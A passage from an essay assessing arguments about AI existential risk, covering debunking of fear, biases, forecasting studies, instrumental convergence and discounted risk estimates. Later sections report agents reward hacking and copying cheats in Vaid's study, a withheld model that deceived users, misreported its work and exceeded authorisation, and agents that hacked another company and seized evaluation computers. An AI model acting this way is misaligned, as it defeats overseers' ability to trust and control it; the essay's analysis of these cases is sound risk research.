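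Some invented numbers illustrate the second premise. Suppose a film frightens 30% of its audience whether or not AI is dangerous. Learning that someone left the cinema frightened should not change our estimate of whether AI is dangerous. But suppose a laboratory test alarms 80% of researchers if a system is dangerous and only 10% if it is safe. Their alarm is then eight times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. Someone who initially thought there was a 5% chance that the system was dangerous should raise that estimate to about 30% on learning that a randomly chosen researcher is alarmed.

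If the evidence supports a 5% risk and a film has raised someone's estimate to 20%, successful debunking should bring them back to 5%, not to zero. Even a tenth of that 5%, or 0.5%, would be above the 0.28% risk that is tolerable in Growiec and Prettner's preferred model, so debunking the fear of AI might leave much of the case for precautions in place.

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him while he was dozing and saw a snake seize its own tail. The dream was no evidence that he was right, but chemists tested the structure and had other reasons to accept it. Likewise, even if Bostrom had thought of the paperclip maximiser after watching *The Terminator*, we would still have to examine his argument that intelligence can serve almost any goal.

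A belief's origin does matter when the believer has no other support for it, as with the pill. It also matters when we are relying on someone else's judgement. Most people can't assess the technical arguments about AI and have to trust those who can. If it turned out that films had caused researchers' alarm, everyone who had trusted them would lose a reason to worry.

The first premise has some support, since stories do affect how people see AI risk. In Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), people who were shown five news items about catastrophic risks from AI raised their ratings of its ability to cause such catastrophes by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect is modest, and news can contain evidence as well as drama. There is less evidence about the deeper causes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of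 Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, says that human-like descriptions may make imaginary future machines more vivid, but that their role in causing misplaced fear needs more research.

Films alone also don't easily explain why people became more frightened when they did, although films can prepare people to be frightened. Skynet had been famous for decades when ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and Agar and Vilaça themselves connect the recent increase in discussion with the achievements of generative AI.

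The second premise is doubtful for some of the causes. People who watch companies learn how powerful organisations behave when they pursue narrow targets, so a fear that comes from watching them is based on some evidence, unlike a fear caused by a pill. Human history is also evidence, although about a different kind of mind. The premise is most plausible for films about Skynet, because studios choose plots that sell tickets, whether or not they are realistic.

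People may also dismiss the danger because it sounds like a film, because they earn their living by building AI, or because nothing like it has happened before. None of these is much evidence about whether AI is safe. Hanson thinks a general fear of change explains much of the worry, but people could also be calm largely because they expect things in general to stay the same. Anyone who uses the debunking argument against one side should be willing to use it against the other, and would then have to go back to the evidence about AI.

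### Biases that make people worry too little

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, gave an early account of how psychological research applies to catastrophes. Some of the biases he discusses could make people worry too much. One is the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more probable than one of its parts, though the whole story can never be more probable than any part. If the paperclip story needed five steps, and each had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole story would have only about a 33% chance. But the paperclip maximiser is just one example of a misaligned optimiser, so a person who estimates the probability of that story and ignores the others with the same ending will underestimate the danger.

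Other biases lead more clearly to complacency. Under the availability heuristic, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and nobody can remember human extinction. Hindsight bias makes past disasters look more predictable than they were, so people may expect a clear warning before the next one. Agar and Vilaça add that good experiences can make us too optimistic about the future. Hyperbolic discounting also tends to make people put off unpleasant precautions as the time for them approaches.

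Scope neglect is the failure to care more when the numbers are larger. In a study from the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of oil. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Yudkowsky suspects that the thought of extinction also makes people switch to a different way of thinking. He describes people who would never hurt a child but who, when they hear that humanity might die out, say that perhaps it doesn't deserve to survive.

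Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested how people judge extinction with a version of Parfit's comparison. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked them in that order then said which step was worse, from nobody to 80% or from 80% to everybody. Choosing the second step means treating extinction as uniquely bad. Some participants got a different version in which the victims were zebras, the catastrophe made people sterile without killing them, a short text reminded participants of the long-term consequences, or the survivors' descendants would live in a utopia. The table shows how many chose the second step.

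| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251 British people, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate deaths and forget about the future. The doubling in the British sample after a short reminder supports this. But the original answers may not have been mistaken. If extinction is only as bad as the deaths and suffering it involves, as an equivalence view holds, the first step is worse.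 The reminder may also have suggested to participants what the researchers wanted them to consider important.

Either side of the debunking argument can use the last column. People who devote themselves to preventing extinction judge it very differently from everyone else, so their concern may come partly from an unusual moral view. But a moral view affects *L*, the size of the loss, and someone who thinks more is at stake can reasonably worry more. The moral view would be a bias only if it also raised their estimate of the probability.

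Coleman and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the chance of extinction within a century. The median was 5% among 185 Americans and 15% among 143 Chinese participants. These estimates are not low compared with the median of 6% in a survey of 80 experts on extinction. But participants said the chance would have to be much higher, typically 30% in the United States and 40% in China, before prevention should be society's highest priority. Another 251 Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight issues, below law and order and above transport.

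In two further experiments, researchers tried to change these priorities. In one, half of the 1,000 American participants first considered a threat to a city of a million people. This reduced how likely extinction had to be before they thought preventing it should come first, from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave it no more priority over healthcare or education than the other half did. In the other experiment, some of the 568 participants spent ten to fifteen minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by its size. Their priorities were no different from those of the untrained participants, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% for the untrained group.

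An estimate that differs so much after a short lesson about multiplication probably isn't based on much evidence. To that extent the critics are right about the public. But people's priorities hardly depended on their estimates, so a person could come to think extinction much more likely and still put it below homelessness. That is a psychological obstacle to taking the danger seriously, however large or small the danger really is.

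Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, say that warnings about extinction from AI have not mobilised the public for long. They attribute this to people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty in imagining exponential growth and the lack of any connection with their own lives. They found that people worry more about lost jobs and damage to mental health and relationships, and checked this by testing messages on 1,063 respondents. This fits badly with the idea that popular films about threats like Skynet have led the public to worry mainly about extinction.

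### What happens when the two sides compare their reasons

If most of the disagreement came from causes unrelated to the evidence, having the two sides explain their views to each other might reveal this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports an attempt to do so in April and May 2023. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), worked with eleven concerned experts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

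The two groups remained far apart. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not why they had changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement probably did not come from misunderstanding.

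The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Most of the disagreement was about later events and starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

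Both starting points are generalisations from history rather than ideas from films, and reasonable people can disagree about which one applies to AI. But psychology may well affect which one a person finds natural, and the Forecasting Research Institute raises the possibility that something other than evidence influenced both groups. Participants thought it would be highly informative to learn whether their peers had changed their minds. The concerned experts also came through referrals from the effective altruism movement and from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, so many may have shared friends and assumptions.

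A reader who commented on the results thought the concerned group had more reason to be biased, because its members may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. That is a good reason to check the concerned group's arguments carefully. But the superforecasters may have been biased too. Expecting little to change often helps build a good forecasting record, although it works badly in a field that is changing fast.

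A larger tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, with 169 participants, provides some evidence of this. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their forecasts on 38 questions with what had happened by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. But both groups had expected too little progress in AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, also from the Institute, gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that AI systems achieved on three tests: experts had said 21% and superforecasters 9% for mathematics, 25% and 7% for general knowledge, and 44% and 20% for reading comprehension. Being wrong about the speed of progress doesn't make someone wrong about extinction, but these errors are the opposite of what we would expect if science fiction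 had led the forecasters to overestimate AI.

The sceptics in the 2023 project were also less dismissive than their 0.12% estimate suggests. They gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group. They would probably not have given such a high estimate if they thought the whole idea came from films.

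Koçak and colleagues compared reasons on a much larger scale, without bringing anyone together. They used several language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each guest's argument into premises, including unspoken ones, and labelled each as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal claim or a value judgement. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these arguments and found nothing invented.

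The models paired the 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with the 106 pessimistic ones and looked in each pair for root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. Claims about causes made up 40% of the root disagreements but only 29% of the premises, and forecasts made up 26% of the root disagreements but only 11% of the premises. Present facts made up 19% of the root disagreements and value judgements 11%. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

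This shows that the public debate is largely about questions that evidence could help to answer. It can't show that evidence convinced the speakers, because Koçak and colleagues analysed the reasons people gave, which they acknowledge may differ from the reasons that moved them. LeCun might be an optimist by temperament and Yampolskiy a pessimist, but whether AI will improve gradually doesn't depend on their temperaments.

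### Whether the concern distracts from present harms

A related complaint is that talk of extinction takes attention away from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of privacy. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Thorstad makes a similar argument and adds that technology companies use the subject to look responsible while avoiding pressure over the damage they cause. Even if these criticisms are right, they have no bearing on how likely extinction is.

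Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the complaint as it appears in the press and find it largely unsupported. They identify four supposed effects of talking about extinction: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians making laws for machines that don't exist. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

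ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the growth in generative AI investment, which rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Executives were influential long before anyone discussed extinction by AI, and those in industries such as tobacco and energy usually played risks down. California's governor signed several bills about deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks. These examples are not a systematic count, and a critic could choose others. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. By the reasoning that applies to debunking arguments, that affiliation is a reason to check the examples but not to dismiss them.

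Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect on the public in three experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The questions differed slightly between experiments.

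| Rating | Experiment 1 (3,000 people, US) | Experiment 2 (3,000 people, US and UK) | Experiment 3 (4,800 people, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential catastrophes (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

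Only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 are statistically significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. Only the −0.42 suggests distraction, but it narrowly misses significance and did not recur in the third and largest experiment. If anything, people who read about extinction became slightly more worried about present harms too, which fits the title of the forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. Participants considered the immediate harms more likely than the existential ones, whatever they had read.

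This is evidence against a simple version of the finite pool of worry, in which each new fear immediately pushes out an old one. It doesn't rule out a slower version, because reading five headlines takes a few minutes and a new fear might take months to push out an old one. People might also worry less about something other than AI, such as the climate, which is Agar and Vilaça's main concern. They admit, though, that 8.1 billion people can divide the worrying between them, so a researcher who thinks only about AI does no harm if enough others think about the climate.

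Distraction could also happen in institutions without showing up in surveys. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can obscure known harms, and says that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open. If a regulator has ten inspectors, each one assigned to look for signs of a coming takeover is one fewer to look for biased hiring software. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that we can care about both, and recommends studying them together so that specialists don't work in isolation. Swoboda and colleagues agree that attention isn't always fixed, but accept that some choices will remain. For example, cleaning biased and abusive text out of training data may be a good use of money for someone worried about discrimination, but do almost nothing to stop a paperclip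 maximiser.

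## How likely the harm is and how soon it might come

Estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is, and how soon it might come, depend on an argument about what very capable AIs would do, how existing AIs behave, and guesses about how fast AI will progress. The argument starts from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means.

### From useful power to a takeover

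Money would help most people to get most of what they want, but very few of them rob banks. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this example to separate three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control of its future.

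Even if power is useful, AIs may not pursue it, because an agent can have several goals and refuse to sacrifice the others for one of them. Thorstad would find the bank's money useful, but he doesn't steal it because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent that does pursue power may want only a little, just as Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month but doesn't want to rule the world. A catastrophe requires an AI that cares so little about people that it would accept their permanent disempowerment to get what it wants.

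The paperclip maximiser is dangerously misaligned by definition, because it has no other goal to weigh against paperclips. The thought experiment therefore illustrates what such a machine would do, but not how likely anyone is to build one. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would also be misaligned, but harmless. Thorstad describes two ways misalignment could be bad enough for an AI to disempower people. The AI might give far too little weight to the harm of doing so, or it might value something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm.

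Nathaniel Sharadin, another philosopher, questions even the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's argument as follows. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals, as putting up an umbrella promotes staying dry unless the umbrella is full of holes. Acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal. So almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire them. Philosophers have explained promoting a goal in terms of either probability or how well an action fits the goal, and Sharadin argues that neither explanation supports the claim that acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal.

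His doubt is plausible when the goal is modest. An AI whose goal is to deliver one parcel would gain almost nothing from owning a continent, and trying to seize one could get it switched off. But it seems hard to deny that a literal paperclip maximiser would gain from acquiring more resources, since more metal makes more paperclips. The objection is stronger against the idea that nearly every goal is dangerous.

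Sharadin also points out that philosophers have used the same kind of argument to reach comforting conclusions. On one reading of Immanuel Kant, everybody has a reason to want a world in which people help one another, because whatever their goals are, they will sometimes need help. That reason would be weaker for an AI powerful enough to manage without anyone's help.

### Counting the goals an AI might have

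In 2021, the AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues tried to formalise instrumental convergence mathematically. Suppose, for example, that an AI can either shut down or stay on and settle in one of three other states. It values the four states at 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order. Shutting down has the highest value in only 6 of the 24 possible orders, so the AI does better by staying on in three quarters of them. With 99 other states instead of three, it would do better by staying on in 99% of the possible orders.

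Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one choice leaves an agent with more options than another, at least as many rearrangements of its values favour that choice as favour the other. This holds whatever the agent's own discount rate. They conclude that agents of this kind would tend to avoid shutting down, since that leaves them with no options. They also conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

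Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown is very different from disempowering humanity. In the theorem, power only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek that too. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an AI's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge set of states in which the AI does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that AIs will tend to go there. Engineers could then make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. A clever AI would more likely notice that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, and treat going there like shutting down. In that case, we can infer little from the number of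 states about what an AI will do, and the argument that it would avoid shutdown is left unsupported.

Thorstad's most convincing objection is that neither people nor AIs get their values at random. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of reassigning his values among these options would favour a crime, but this doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. AI Frontiers similarly criticises the classic arguments for AI risk for treating an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals.

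These objections defeat the argument that infers a takeover from counting goals, but they don't show which goals training produces. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin 2026) gives a worrying answer. It reproduces three lectures that Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave in Toronto in November 2026, with an introduction by the podcaster Rob Wiblin. According to the introduction, Christiano argues that current training produces models with the goal of scoring highly, and that they increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to do so. If he is right, misaligned goals would be a predictable result of how companies train AI, and the argument wouldn't need to assume that goals are drawn at random.

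### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the case for concern into six premises and gives each a probability. The AIs he has in mind need not be maximisers, but they beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.

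| What happens by 2070 | Probability if the rows above are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such AIs | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the AIs in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
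| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Even if people can build these AIs and have strong incentives to do so, his figures in the next three rows together give only about a 10% chance that humanity loses control.

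Small disagreements about the probabilities in the rows produce large disagreements about the result. Adding ten percentage points to every probability (and capping the last at 100%) raises the result to about 13%, while subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.6%, a roughly eightfold difference.

Carlsmith warns that multiplying the premises' probabilities can also mislead. People may fail to fully imagine a world in which the earlier premises are true, and so give the later ones too little probability. They also hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the total probability. And a catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false, for example if somebody without any strong incentive built a dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity. But he also suspects that very specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong,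 and admits that most of the people heta​lks to most about AI are worried about it.

The probabilities in the first two rows now look much too low. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers. If we set both rows to 100% and leave the rest unchanged, the total rises from 5% to about 10%. The remaining doubt is whether such AIs would seek power and whether people could stop them.

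### How present AIs differ from a maximiser

Language models first learn to imitate human writing, in which people have competing goals and limit how far they pursue each one. AI Frontiers argues that this is why the models became very good at reasoning without becoming maximisers. It is hard to imagine one fetching some paperclips for a user and then using up the world's resources to check that it had counted them correctly.

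Thorstad tried a similar case on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. He asked it to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it will do when breaking a rule would earn it a better score.

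Companies no longer train AI models only by imitation. They also train reasoning models on problems in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and reward whatever methods work. AI Frontiers compares this to the training of the game-playing program AlphaZero and warns that it could make models less human-like again. Human-like AIs could also be dangerous, since people understand one another's values quite well and still fight wars over scarce resources.

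### Agents that copy each other's cheating

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how AI agents behave when breaking a rule would bring success. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write special code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by making its code produce the wrong answer that the test expected. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

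When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and told them that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. A third of them cheated in the first round, before seeing any of their teammates' work. Among agents who later saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. In another, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents who had not seen one. Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three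 rounds.

The agents broke a rule that their instructions stated plainly, though no one had given them a bad goal. This counts against the hope that AIs will behave well because they understand what people want. But the agents didn't behave much like a paperclip maximiser, since they cheated on one test and sought no wider power. Their behaviour depended heavily on the situation. In one experiment, a warning from an honest teammate reduced the number of cheats from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A machine with one fixed final goal would have no reason to become honest because a colleague disapproved, unless it expected to be caught.

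The results also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid notes that every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and that in most experiments the first cheat was planted. The study is evidence of a danger that the paperclip story leaves out, in which many ordinary agents pick up a bad habit from one another.

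### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to handle complex tasks with less human help. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately report what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

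Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, on a trade-off behind the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Users want a model that keeps working when it meets an obstacle without going beyond what they have authorised. Astra was less lazy than earlier models but worse at staying within its instructions. This is relevant to instrumental convergence because the persistence that makes an agent useful can also lead it to get around the people in charge.

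The case doesn't show that the model had a final goal of its own or wanted power. It also shows people correcting a problem in time, since testing revealed the fault and the company held the model back. Tests like these would protect less against the AI in Bostrom's story, which behaves well on purpose until nobody can stop it.

In a more alarming case in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, when they were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test. In his lectures, Christiano described them as cheating to get a good mark. According to Christiano and Wiblin, the agents eventually took over the computers running their evaluation. Christiano thinks the hack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and didn't aim to take over completely.

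This is probably the closest real example of instrumental convergence, because agents seized computers to achieve a goal as ordinary as passing a test. However, the test was about hacking, so it is weaker evidence of what agents would do on a task like booking flights. The two missing elements are what would turn a serious security breach into a catastrophe.

### Which of the sceptics' doubts still hold

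Part of the sceptics' case is now out of date. Thorstad observes that many examples of AIs learning the wrong goal come from very simple systems. In one, designers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. He expects such mistakes to become less likely as systems become more capable and learn from a wider range of situations. Some may become less likely, but Vaid's agents and the agents that hacked Hugging Face were far from simple.

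Another argument in the AI Frontiers article has become less convincing. Peter Salib, who co-wrote the article, argued in 2024 that a rational AI might not want to build a more powerful successor, because it couldn't be sure that the successor would share its goals. But AI companies want successors built and give that work to their AIs, so a dangerous acceleration wouldn't require any AI to want a successor.

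Thorstad's main doubt was that no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment that a catastrophe would require. That is still true, and nobody has seen an AI try to disempower humanity. People who worry can answer that the first serious attempt might succeed, so we should not expect to see an example in advance. That is a good reason not to treat the lack of examples as proof of safety, but it is not by itself a reason to think a catastrophe is likely.

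Even the most alarmed people agree that the danger does not come from today's models. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 because of the risk of extinction, as saying, "Right now there's no risk of extinction." He thinks current models could do a lot of damage to infrastructure but are not smart enough to outsmart humanity. He fears an AI that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

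### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

The forecast that AI will soon surpass humans is separate from the forecast that it will kill them, but the two are easy to confuse because the same people often make both.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying there is "a reasonable chance" that within a year companies will produce AIs much better than humans at almost everything. Patel puts Christiano's estimate at a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, there will be a superintelligence within a year that could overthrow the government. Christiano used to expect slower progress. Patel's earlier interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, describes his timelines as relatively modest, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

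He has changed his mind partly because of recent results. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he cited a benchmark of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. A year ago, AIs could do less than 2% of them acceptably, and now they can do around 40%. He also said that AI made more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade. Over two months, he raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds, though he has little confidence in the data.

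Machine learning may not speed up as mathematics did. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's view that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but also attracts more investment. Outsiders can't easily check how far the acceleration has gone, because the AI companies hold most of the relevant data. Christiano said three researchers from METR, which tests AI systems, spent weeks at Anthropic studying private data and reached a conclusion similar to his, but couldn't publish the results.

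Others expect a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, would happen before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, which is much later than Christiano's forecast but still within the lifetimes of most people alive today.

To estimate the risk of catastrophe, we multiply the forecast chance of such an AI by the chance that it would cause a catastrophe. The last four rows of Carlsmith's table put the second chance at about 10%. Combined with Erdil's 20%, this means about a 2% chance that an explosion happens before 2029 and ends in catastrophe. Someone who accepted the same forecast but put the chance of catastrophe after an explosion at 50% would get a risk of 10%, five times as high.

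### Forecasts of catastrophe

In his Toronto lectures, Christiano said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." He means that AIs pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that nobody, including the American president, could stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards, but a takeover would not necessarily cause extinction.

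Christiano and Wiblin also report his view that a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He doesn't expect anyone to do that fully, so 50% is not his overall estimate. In the lecture he declined to give an overall number, because there is no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to base one on. But in September, according to Infobae, he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and called these figures personal judgements. They imply a risk of about 11% over the second and third years if the first passes safely.

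Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, personally estimates a more than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that he also said the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising from AIs that improve themselves.

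International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that the computer scientist Wendy Hall suspected some of this talk was "PR and marketing", since OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies do have a reason to make their products sound powerful, but this explains Coxon's warning less well, since he had just resigned and was accusing his former employer of irresponsibility. Anthropic also took a calmer view than its researchers in its own risk assessment, published in August. It described the risk of catastrophic harm from automated AI research as low, though it was less confident of this than before.

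In surveys of larger groups, "catastrophe" can mean very different things. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe in this study was anything that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, so an AI failure that expensive would qualify. IDM also cites an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament, where the estimated chance of AI causing human extinction this century was about 3%.

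None of these estimates is based on a long record of similar events, and forecasters who underestimated AI progress may also have underestimated the danger. The estimates still give some idea of the range. Carlsmith and Hubinger both put the risk above 10%, but Hubinger's estimate covers ten years and Carlsmith's covers nearly fifty.

### What a 3% discount rate does to these dates

The table discounts each forecast of catastrophe at 3% a year, counting from the end of 2026. It places the harm at the end of the forecast period, which makes the effect of discounting as large as possible. For estimates of "more than 10%", it uses 10%.

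| Forecast | Probability | Years until the end of the period | Weight left at 3% | Probability × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, loss of control within one year | 4% | 1 | 0.97 | 3.9% |
| Christiano, loss of control within three years | 15% | 3 | 0.92 | 13.7% |
| Hubinger, extinction within a decade | 10% | 10 | 0.74 | 7.4% |
| Carlsmith, existential catastrophe by 2070 | 10% | 44 | 0.27 | 2.7% |
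| Tournament, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 74 | 0.11 | 0.3% |

If Christiano or Hubinger is right about the timing, discounting makes little difference. It reduces the weight of a harm by at most 9% if the harm comes within three years, and by at most 26% if it comes within ten. If the risk is spread evenly over the decade, the average reduction is about 13%. Delaying a catastrophe from three years away to ten reduces its weight as much as lowering its probability from 15% to about 12%, and nobody can estimate the probability that precisely.

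A slower forecast, such as Erdil's, makes little difference. If full automation came in 2040 and a catastrophe followed in the same year, the harm would keep about two thirds of its weight. If the catastrophe came twenty years later, the harm would keep a little over a third.

Discounting matters much more to someone who expects the danger late in the century. A 3% rate of pure time preference removes nearly three quarters of the weight of a harm in 2070 and nearly nine tenths in 2100. A 10% chance of catastrophe two centuries from now would count for no more than a 0.03% chance today. Someone who accepts that rate can reasonably care very little about a catastrophe that far away, even if it is quite likely.

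These weights apply only to the people the catastrophe would kill, because at a 3% discount rate later generations lose most of their weight no matter how soon the catastrophe happens.

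## Whether to act now on an uncertain future harm
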